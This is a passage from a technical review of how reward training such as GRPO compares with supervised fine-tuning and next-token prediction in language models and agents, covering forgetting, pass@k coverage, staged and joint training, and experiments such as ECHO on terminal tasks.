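Changing the source of the answers, while keeping the loss and the number of answers fixed, moved the average by 7 points. With enough answers from the GRPO-trained model, SFT matched GRPO. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to be conclusive, because the researchers trained each model only once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the corresponding averages were 42.5 for GRPO, 42.1 for SFT on the GRPO-trained model's answers and 39.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's.

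About 71% of the answers in the larger sets were wrong. Hou and colleagues included them to match everything GRPO had sampled. Adding them helped slightly, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain sound steps. This would be odd if SFT copied its data faithfully, and it suggests that the model learned ways of working more than particular answers.

The models' reasoning differed less than the averages suggest. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, offers ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on 15,607 answers written by Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, probably because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between that model and GRPO. Without those two tests, the averages would be 37.5 before training, 41.7 for that model and 44.7 for GRPO, reducing GRPO's lead from 9 points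 to 3.

These experiments do not show that developers could have done without the reward. The best answers in Hou and colleagues' study came from a model that GRPO had already trained on the same problems, so SFT was passing on what GRPO had found.

Part of the benefit may come from the problems that reward training learns from. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, so it learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of reward training's advantage to this filtering, in models that read images, and proposes filtering SFT data as well. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised better after they removed the problems that GRPO had never solved, even though this cut the training data from 15,000 answers to about 10,000.

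### Forgetting old skills

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The learning rate alone can change how much a model forgets, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old skills. Old skills stayed almost level with GRPO as the new one improved, but declined with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference.

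The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, so it can be calculated without testing the old skills. The researchers studied it most closely in a small image network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so many different distributions of answers were perfect. There, a curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

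If distance from the starting model causes the forgetting, SFT should cause little of it when the demonstrations stay close to what that model would already do. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect labels with the smallest KL divergence from the starting network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reward training did. SFT on answers from a reward-trained model also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

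GRPO differs from SFT in two respects that could keep the KL divergence low: it samples from the current model, and it also learns from failures. The researchers separated these on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Samples from the current model | Fixed samples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Reward of 1 or 0, no baseline | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

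SimPO trains a model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones. The two methods in the left-hand column forgot less than the two on the right, and they forgot little overall. The top row is the most informative because both of its methods apply the ordinary prediction loss to correct answers and differ only in where those answers come from. The top-left method forgot little without learning from failures, which is evidence against the explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025) that learning from failures makes a model resistant to forgetting.

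Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model. In the three-command example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, if the second and third commands both work, the closest perfect policy keeps their probabilities in a 2:1 ratio and has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting model. SFT on demonstrations that always use the third command leads to a divergence of 2.30, nearly twice as large.

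The proof assumes that training repeatedly selects the successful samples and then fits the policy to them completely. Small steps on the logits, with fresh samples each time, behave differently. As calculated earlier, they widen the ratio to 14:1 by the time the first command has dropped to 1%. The KL divergence at that point is about 1.34, compared with 1.14 for a policy that keeps the 2:1 ratio. So reward training stays near the closest solution in this example without reaching it. (The proof also concerns the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one, while the best predictor of forgetting runs in the opposite direction. In the digit task, both directions predicted forgetting well.)

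In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, which included refusing harmful requests. SFT on answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caused the most forgetting and GRPO the least. They also ran GRPO without a KL penalty, which made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

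In one of their methods, which is a harder test for the theory, they sampled answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the distribution of a model's own correct answers is the perfect policy closest to the starting model, so this training should have caused little forgetting. But it caused considerably more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the new task. A plausible reason is that the training repeated a limited sample of those answers, which pulls the model towards particular texts. The learning rate also contributed. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes.

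Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially, even with the SFT loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes reward training's advantage to the difference between the two objectives, in particular their directions of KL divergence. The experiments are more direct evidence for the role of fresh samples, since most of the benefit remains when only the samples change. Sampling once per pass also takes less compute than sampling at every step.

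### Problems solved in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better. With many attempts, the starting models solved more problems, and this held across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

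That contrast changes the data as well as the loss. The stronger model's answers contain methods that the student might never produce. If SFT used only the student's own correct answers, it would have the same limit as reward training, because problems the student never solves would add no training text.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examined which problems a model loses. He trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics, using three random seeds, and drew 256 answers to each test problem:

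| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with Zhou's safeguard | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Here the starting model overtook the GRPO-trained model only at 256 attempts, and its 0.8-point lead was about as large as the variation between seeds. On MATH500, an easier set, the GRPO-trained model stayed ahead even at 256 attempts.

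The overall change is small, but the changes within some groups of problems are larger. Zhou found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the starting model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. GRPO often gets no signal from such problems because all eight attempts in a group fail. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct solution can disappear before GRPO reinforces it.

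The safeguard draws eight answers from the starting model for each training problem. If none is correct, it replaces the reward loss on that problem with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. This improved the score at every number of attempts, which supports the explanation. But the size of the effect is uncertain because the published counts conflict, with 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group and only 201 across all groups.

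Stopping early also helped. In one run, the model scored 25.0% with a single attempt and 70.2% on pass@256 at step 300. The next 700 steps left the single-attempt score unchanged but reduced variety, lowering pass@256 to 68.4%.

A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solved to unsolved, so pass@256 fell. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting level on difficult tests. The model can still learn from such problems whenever a later group of attempts includes a success.

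Longer training can also widen the range of problems a model can solve if developers protect variety. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer on a broad mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model. Their model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The later steps of Zhou's training, which reduced coverage, used a single subject and no KL penalty. The two results are compatible if coverage falls because training is narrow and lacks a KL penalty, not because it runs for many steps.

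The measure is also flawed, because a model given hundreds of attempts at a question whose answer is a short number can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, reward training did extend what the model could solve. The claim that reward only sharpens existing skills is therefore too strong. That limitation is a real risk when rewards are right-or-wrong and the model rarely solves the problem, but Clay and colleagues found that partial credit can remove it.

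### Predicting text after learning to act

Reward training might also make a model worse at the prediction it learned in pre-training. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human preferences were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. The preference-trained models' answers to the same prompt also tended to share certain phrases. The researchers suggest that these phrases work as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent. Putting more probability on them leaves less for documents that continue differently.

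The three-command example shows why some loss of this kind is to be expected. If people type the commands with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the starting model's prediction loss is 1.05. Suppose the second and third commands both work, and reward training moves the model's probabilities to 0.01, 0.92 and 0.07. The model becomes a better agent, but its loss on what people type rises to 2.60. It would also be worse for simulating how a population behaves, since half of that population would still type the first command, which the model now gives a probability of only 0.01.

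Training on narrow demonstrations can also make a model worse at predicting. Preference training normally follows SFT on dialogues, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which stage caused the decline. The terminal agent of Shrivastava and colleagues is a cleaner case because it isolates reward training, which barely changed the agent's predictions of terminal output. Learning to act therefore doesn't always make a model worse at predicting, at least when it predicts a computer's output.

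The experiment by Damani and colleagues isolates the reward's effect on calibration. Calibration on unfamiliar questions worsened when the model was rewarded only for correctness, and improved when a Brier score was added to the reward. Both copies of the model learned from their own samples, so the source of the text can't explain the difference. Training on fresh samples may protect a model's old skills, but it doesn't make the model's confidence accurate when the reward doesn't depend on that confidence.

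## Experiments with prediction first and reward afterwards

Reward training normally follows prediction training. Several groups have varied the prediction stage and measured what reward training then added. The clearest results come from small, artificial tasks, where researchers control all of the model's input.

### Rare demonstrations

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained small models to compute parity, the product of a list of bits that are each +1 or −1. Short training examples gave the bits and then the answer. Long examples also gave the running product after each bit. For the bits −1, +1, −1, the short answer is "+1" and the long one is "−1, −1, +1".

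Theorists believe a neural network needs exponentially many short examples to learn parity, because the answer depends on every bit at once. Long examples are easy to learn from, since each step multiplies only two numbers.

With 50 bits and long examples making up 25% of the text, training on the prediction loss alone seemed to fail. After 12.8 million examples, the model's preferred answer was right only half the time, no better than chance. When 75% of the examples were long, the model soon answered perfectly. In runs with 25 bits, the shift from failure to success came when long examples made up about a third of the text.

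The model had learned parity from the rare long examples. When the researchers sampled its answers, 25% were long, and these were correct. The other 75% were short guesses, half of them correct, so overall accuracy was 62.5%. The prediction loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model reproduced the proportions of long and short answers in its training text.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, hid this skill. A long answer always starts with the first bit, and a short answer matches the first bit half the time, so the most probable first token is the first bit. If $p$ is the share of long examples, a calibrated model continues past that token with probability $2p/(1+p)$. At $p = 0.25$ this is 40%, so greedy decoding stops after one token. The probability passes 50% at $p = 1/3$, where the researchers saw the change.

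Reward shifts the proportions because long answers are right more often. In STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successes, the first round keeps all the long answers and half the short ones. The new share of long answers is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, which is already past the threshold. Each further round doubles the odds of a long answer:

| Round of STaR | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
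| Long answers | 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Accuracy when sampling | 62.5% | 70% | 79% | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the model fits each round's data exactly and never learns to answer correctly in one step. The reward does not itself favour length, so the answers grow longer only because longer answers are more often correct.

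The transformers behaved much as this calculation predicts. With GRPO, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few samples, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. In some runs that switched to GRPO too early, the transformers produced longer answers without learning to get them right.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove the result for a simpler model, a chain of linear classifiers that each predict one token. The theorem assumes that long examples make up less than a third of the text, that pre-training has matched the proportions closely enough, and that the reward checks every step of a long answer. Under these assumptions, the number of STaR rounds needed for perfect greedy answers grows only with $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. If 1% of the examples are long, six rounds are enough in the idealised calculation. The total number of training steps is polynomial in the number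 of bits if long examples are not exponentially rare.

The theorem is weaker evidence that prediction alone must fail. Its first classifier is linear in the bits, so it can't compute parity in one step however much data it is trained on. A transformer can compute parity in one step, and training on prediction alone did eventually succeed with 11 or 12 bits. The failure also depends on greedy decoding. If a model is right 62.5% of the time on a two-way question, a majority vote over enough samples would give the correct answer. So in this task, reward training makes the model use a method it has already learned from text.

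The same pattern appeared in multiplication. A small model was first trained on five-digit problems, a quarter of which included the working. Its greedy accuracy was close to zero before GRPO and rose rapidly once GRPO began. With seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of the examples, the model did not learn to multiply by writing out the working in the first stage in any of three runs, so reward training could not reinforce that method.

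The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included reasoning. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning on every problem. The GRPO-trained model then went further, writing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this second phase drew on the model's original pre-training, which they did not control.

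### Predicting the state of a Rubik's cube

Predicting the next observation teaches a model what actions do, whereas demonstrations teach it which actions to take. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of prediction also prepares a model to learn from reward. Their transformers read the colours of a scrambled Rubik's cube and wrote a sequence of moves. The text never showed the cube after a move, so the model had to track the cube's state internally.

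Some models first trained on random moves, predicting the colour of every square after each one. All models learned to predict the moves of shortest solutions, and GRPO then gave a reward of 1 for a solved cube. A third group predicted colours and moves at the same time before GRPO. For comparison, the researchers gave other copies more fine-tuning on the data that GRPO would have used. The table gives the share of standard 3×3 cubes solved with at most three moves more than necessary, averaged over five runs:

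| Prediction stage | Before GRPO | After more fine-tuning instead | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Cube states, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Cube states and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO added 2.2 points to the first model and about 4 points to each of the others. The second model finished 11 points ahead of the first, but it was already nearly 9 points ahead before GRPO began.

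Gupta and colleagues measured how well a model tracked the cube by training probes, simple classifiers that predict each square's colour from the model's internal activations. On the smaller 2×2 cube, the probes were right 39% of the time without state training and 75% after five passes through an eighth of the available state data. They also overwrote the model's internal representation of the cube with that of a different cube. Models with state training switched to a good move for the substituted cube more often than models without it, which is evidence that they use this representation to choose their moves.

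The researchers then varied only the amount of state training, which gave 41 models for each size of cube, and sorted them into six groups by probe accuracy. The average gains from GRPO, in percentage points, were:

| Probe accuracy | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 cube | 0.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 23.9 |
| 3×3 cube | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

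The correlation is strong on the 2×2 cube, at 0.80, but only 0.35 across all the models on the 3×3 cube. Gupta and colleagues report 0.84 after leaving out the lowest group, whose weak models had the most room to improve. That explanation is reasonable, but they made the exclusion after seeing the results, and the gains in the remaining groups differ by little more than a point.

The correlation also doesn't establish that a better internal representation of the cube helped GRPO. State training had already raised the success rate before GRPO, and a higher success rate gives GRPO more rewards to learn from. Without any state training, the 2×2 model in this series solved about 0.01% of cubes both before and after GRPO. With the most state training, it solved 12.9% before GRPO and 37.7% after.

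Runs with more state training in this series also had more training overall, so the researchers also divided a fixed set of data between states and solutions. In the longest runs, accuracy peaked on both cubes when an eighth of the data went to states. A larger share left too little data for learning to solve the cube. With the one-eighth share, GRPO raised the success rate from 15.8% to 63.8% on 2×2 cubes that were nine moves from solved.

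### Prediction loss and the returns to reward training

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied when developers should stop the prediction stage. They used chess, where it was practical to repeat the whole training sequence many times. Their models first learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. SFT then taught them to list possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, GRPO trained them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

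The researchers ran GRPO from 36 pre-trained checkpoints, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They fitted the share of medium-hard puzzles solved in a single attempt, $R$, with the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the prediction loss on unseen human games, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pre-training tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the computation used for reward training. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The first term is the score when $C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{ref}}$, and the second adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$.

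Pre-training affects two parts of the formula. A lower prediction loss raises the first term. With the published constants, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score at the reference amount from about 14% to 24%. More pre-training tokens also make the score rise faster during reward training, and a larger model has a smaller effect in the same direction. The relationship between prediction loss and score is the better supported of the two, because ranking the checkpoints by prediction loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by their scores after extensive reward training.

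The best split of computation between pre-training and reward training depends on the total budget. Shen and colleagues combined their formula with a standard one that predicts the loss from model size and data, then searched for the best split at each budget. The share for reward training rose from about 20%, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, to about 28%, where a 680-million-parameter model was best. With a small budget, further pre-training helps more than early reward training. These percentages are approximate because the score changes little near the optimum. They are also shares of arithmetic operations, and the shares of training time would be different because a model generates rollouts more slowly than it processes existing text.

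Prediction matters relatively more for pass@16. Reward training left this score almost flat in the larger models, and more pre-training often raised it further. Changes in the probabilities of individual moves help explain why. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. The rise of unlikely correct moves is further evidence that reward training does more than strengthen existing tendencies.

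The formula predicts well within the range of the experiments. When the researchers left out one run at a time, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those from smaller models, it was about 5 points. Frontier models are far larger, and chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so the 20% to 28% range does not show how a frontier developer should allocate its budget. The general pattern reappeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pre-training reached higher scores and improved faster under reward.

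Two studies of language models found that later training doesn't fully replace earlier exposure. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* compares models pre-trained with and without reasoning data. Those trained with it led by an average of 9.3% after the same supervised fine-tuning and 19% after reward training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reports that reward training extends a skill to new contexts only if pre-training included at least a little exposure to those contexts. It also found that mid-training, an extra stage of prediction on selected data after general pre-training, gave better results than reward training alone for the same amount of computation.

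### Changing the prediction stage to suit the reward

The prediction loss can't be the whole story, because two models with a similar loss can respond differently to reward. Wu and colleagues, whose *Diversity or Precision?* treats next-token prediction as a one-step policy gradient, used that view to alter the loss itself. They multiplied each token's loss by

$$w = p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the true token. At $\beta = 0$ the weight is 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\beta = -0.25$ the weight rises to as much as 1.14 for tokens of middling probability, and the model ends up with more concentrated predictions. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to as little as 0.81, and the predictions stay more spread out. Another version penalised tokens outside the model's 100 most likely choices.

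Wu and colleagues found that the concentrated model did better under reward than the spread-out model, even though the spread-out model tries more varied answers. They pre-trained models on 500 billion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and then used GRPO on mathematics. The different settings reached similar prediction losses in pre-training. In both a 4-billion-parameter model and a larger one that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the concentrated version stayed ahead throughout reward training in average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@64. The spread-out version quickly lost its variety once GRPO began, and its answers became much shorter.

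A possible drawback is that a loss whose weight depends on $p$ is no longer a proper scoring rule, so training doesn't settle on exactly the true probabilities. Changes this small should distort them only slightly.

The training text matters as well as the loss. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another chess study, compares two kinds of SFT before reward training. Models trained to name the best move directly became the strongest players, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, their reasoning matched their moves, and reward training was more stable.

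### Agents that first predict outcomes

For an agent, predicting what a web page or terminal will return is the counterpart of predicting cube states. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposes several actions other than the expert's, and a program carries them out and records what happens. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

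The model then trains on these records with the ordinary prediction loss, predicting each resulting state from the earlier state and the action, all written as text. No reward is involved, so the method works on websites that give no reliable sign of success. The records can outnumber the expert's steps by up to ten to one. Afterwards, the same model trains on the expert's actions with standard SFT. (In a second method, the model compares the outcomes with the expert's and writes out why the expert's action was better, then trains on that reasoning.)

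Both methods beat SFT on demonstrations alone across eight environments, which included websites, tool use and long planning tasks. They also matched its performance with half the expert data or less. Where a reward was available, reward training reached substantially higher scores when it started from these models than when it started from ordinary SFT.

These results extend the cube experiment to realistic agents. The data suit this purpose because they include outcomes of the agent's own actions, which correct the error in the two-door problem, although the first stage also includes outcomes of the expert's actions. Coverage is still limited because every exploratory action branches off from the expert's path, so an agent that makes three mistakes in a row reaches states that the data don't include.

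*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) used the same order of training at a larger scale. After general pre-training, Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, learned from records of Python programs running line by line and of agents working in Docker's isolated software environments. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by reward training on coding, mathematics and software engineering.

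*Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the format of the Python records. Each executed line is an action, and the values of the program's variables are the state. If a function receives `x = 3` and runs `y = x + 1`, the model has to predict the state `{"x": .., "y": 4}`, where two dots mark an unchanged variable. Ordinary code shows only the instructions, so these records provide information the model would otherwise have to infer. However, the order of execution comes from the program rather than from an agent's choices.

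Code World Model shows that training on prediction first and reward afterwards is practical for a large model. It is weaker evidence that predicting execution improves later reward training, because the final model also benefited from the rest of its training. Meta's team describes its results on agents as first steps. It released the model's weights from the end of mid-training, SFT and reward training, so others can compare the stages.

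### Predictions that go out of date

Training on prediction first teaches a model about the situations in its data. Reward training then changes which commands the agent runs, and therefore which outputs it sees. In Early Experience, the exploratory actions come from the model before any of this training, so the forecasts learned from them may fit the final agent less well.

Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, measured a related effect while trying to make reward training faster. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, spent nearly half its time waiting for commands to finish. A second model, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted each command's output so that the agent could start on its next command early. If the prediction was wrong in any detail, the system discarded the work begun early. The predictor's loss counted only observation tokens, which the usual mask for agents excludes.

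The predictions matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of attempts. The rate was 97% for the `mkdir` command, which creates a folder and normally prints nothing, and 80% for `cat`, which prints a file that the agent has often already seen. It was almost zero for `date`.

To test whether the predictor had to keep learning, Montgomery and colleagues froze one copy of it after 100 steps of the agent's reward training and kept updating another on new rollouts. The updated copy was 4.8 percentage points more accurate at step 200 and 9.1 points more accurate at step 500. Its advantage in time saved per rollout also grew, from 0.3 to 1.7 seconds.

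Stale predictions would explain the widening gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. By step 500, the updated copy had trained for five times as long as the frozen one, so some of its lead may come simply from more training. A cleaner test would give the frozen copy the same amount of extra training on rollouts from the early agent.

The predictor was also separate from the agent. When one model does both jobs, reward training changes the weights it uses to predict. This did little harm in the terminal agent of Shrivastava and colleagues. But when a staged experiment reports only the final task score, readers can't tell whether the model still predicted accurately at the end or whether learning to predict had only given the agent a better start. Training on both losses at once avoids part of this problem, because each new batch of rollouts also updates the predictions.

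## Experiments that train one model on both losses at once

A trainer can add the two losses together and update the model on the sum. OpenAI did so in 2022 with InstructGPT, to limit the damage that reward training did to older skills. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that their reward-trained model had become worse at reading comprehension and translation. They then mixed ordinary pre-training text into the reward training and maximised

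$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}\Big[r - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The right-hand term is the prediction loss with its sign reversed, weighted by $\gamma$. Training on both terms reduced the decline on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward more and never fully restored the reading scores.

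That text was unrelated to anything the model had done. The observation tokens in an agent's rollouts are related to its actions, but the standard mask leaves them out of the loss. In 2026 several groups put them back in, hoping to teach the agent how its environment behaves.

### ECHO

Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research published ECHO in May 2026. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\text{action tokens}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}(\text{observation tokens}), \qquad \lambda = 0.05,$$

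where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ is the average cross-entropy over the terminal output in a rollout.

An ECHO training step begins as in plain GRPO, with 16 scored attempts at a task. The trainer then runs the model once over each finished transcript. This forward pass has to include the terminal's output because every later command depends on it, so it yields a probability for every token. GRPO uses only the probabilities at the action positions. ECHO also uses those at the observation positions. It averages their negative logarithms, multiplies by 0.05 and adds the result to the GRPO loss. One backward pass then updates the weights. The method needs no extra rollouts and no second model.

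The prediction term acts like a small constant advantage on the terminal's tokens. For the eight attempts at the git task, the weights would be as follows, before each loss averages over its tokens:

| | Successful attempt (1 of 8) | Failed attempt (7 of 8) | Any attempt, if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Observation tokens | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

So the model learns what git printed even when all eight attempts fail. One kind of text stays masked, the standard warning that the program running the commands puts in front of the output when the agent writes a malformed command. The model had memorised those warnings within about 60 steps.

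Shrivastava and colleagues trained on 8,770 terminal tasks for 500 steps. They started from Qwen3-8B, from Qwen3-14B, and from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already gone through SFT on about 15,000 demonstrations by a larger model. They tested the results on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark with 89 tasks. The table gives pass@1:

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
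|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The TerminalBench-2.0 scores roughly doubled for two of the three models, but from small counts. Out of 445 attempts (five per task), the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes to 23 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 23 to 48. The paper reports a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The smaller model's gain of 2.5 points is barely larger than that, while the larger model's gain of 5.6 points is well above it. The held-out tasks give better evidence for the smaller models, with gains of 9 and 10 points and an uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each score.

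The models trained with ECHO learned to predict terminal output. The researchers measured this on 2,168 transcripts by another model, Qwen3-32B, so a low loss could not come merely from a model's familiarity with its own output. GRPO alone barely changed the loss on terminal output. ECHO lowered Qwen3-8B's loss from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on the held-out tasks, raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 0.75 to 0.93. On an internal set of 71 less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

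ECHO also made up for some of the missing demonstrations. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO and no demonstrations scored 63.7%, about the same as the 63.5% it scored when trained on demonstrations and then with GRPO. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO without demonstrations had 23 successes, which closed roughly half the gap between GRPO without demonstrations (12) and GRPO with them (34), though the counts are too low for a precise estimate. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach both how a terminal reacts and which strategy to follow, while prediction teaches only how a terminal reacts. These results fit that explanation.

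Both 8-billion-parameter agents also hit the time limit less often on TerminalBench-2.0. The share of attempts that timed out fell from 19.8% to 9.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 45.2% to 24.7% for the model with demonstrations. It rose from 40.7% to 43.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model, even though that model had the largest gain in successes.

### Prediction with the reward switched off

Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the GRPO term and continued training their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model on the prediction loss alone for up to 100 steps. The agent still ran commands in new tasks, but the training included no signal of whether an attempt had succeeded.

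| Tasks used for further training | Rollouts kept | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as before | All | +3.8 points |
| Writing Python scripts | Only those with valid commands throughout | +10.0 points |
| Internal set of 71 tasks | Only those with valid commands throughout | +5.2 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 harder tasks | Only those with valid commands throughout | −3.9 points |

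Any rise in success is surprising, because the prediction loss does not favor commands that work. The gains must come through the weights that prediction and action share. The researchers think the split arises because a Python script returns error traces and printed values that point to the next change, while the tasks in the last row depend on files and processes that the output rarely shows. They had found that without the filter, the model learned to predict its own malformed commands and loops.

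The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The published changes are the best that the model reached on each set, so they overstate the typical change. The model had also already had 500 steps of reward training, so the runs show that a competent agent can sometimes improve further without a reward, but they don't show that prediction could have made it competent.

### When prediction outweighs the reward

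The weight of 0.05 came from a sweep between 0.001 and 0.2. Weights from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Below that range, the prediction loss fluctuated or rose. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed and produced rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The main text gives a weight of 0.05 for every run, but the appendix gives 0.02 for the model with demonstrations.

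This resembles the dark-room objection to active inference, in which an agent seeks out whatever it can predict. But ECHO's loss doesn't contain that incentive. Write $\ell_\theta(a)$ for the prediction loss on the output of command $a$. The full gradient of the expected loss has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

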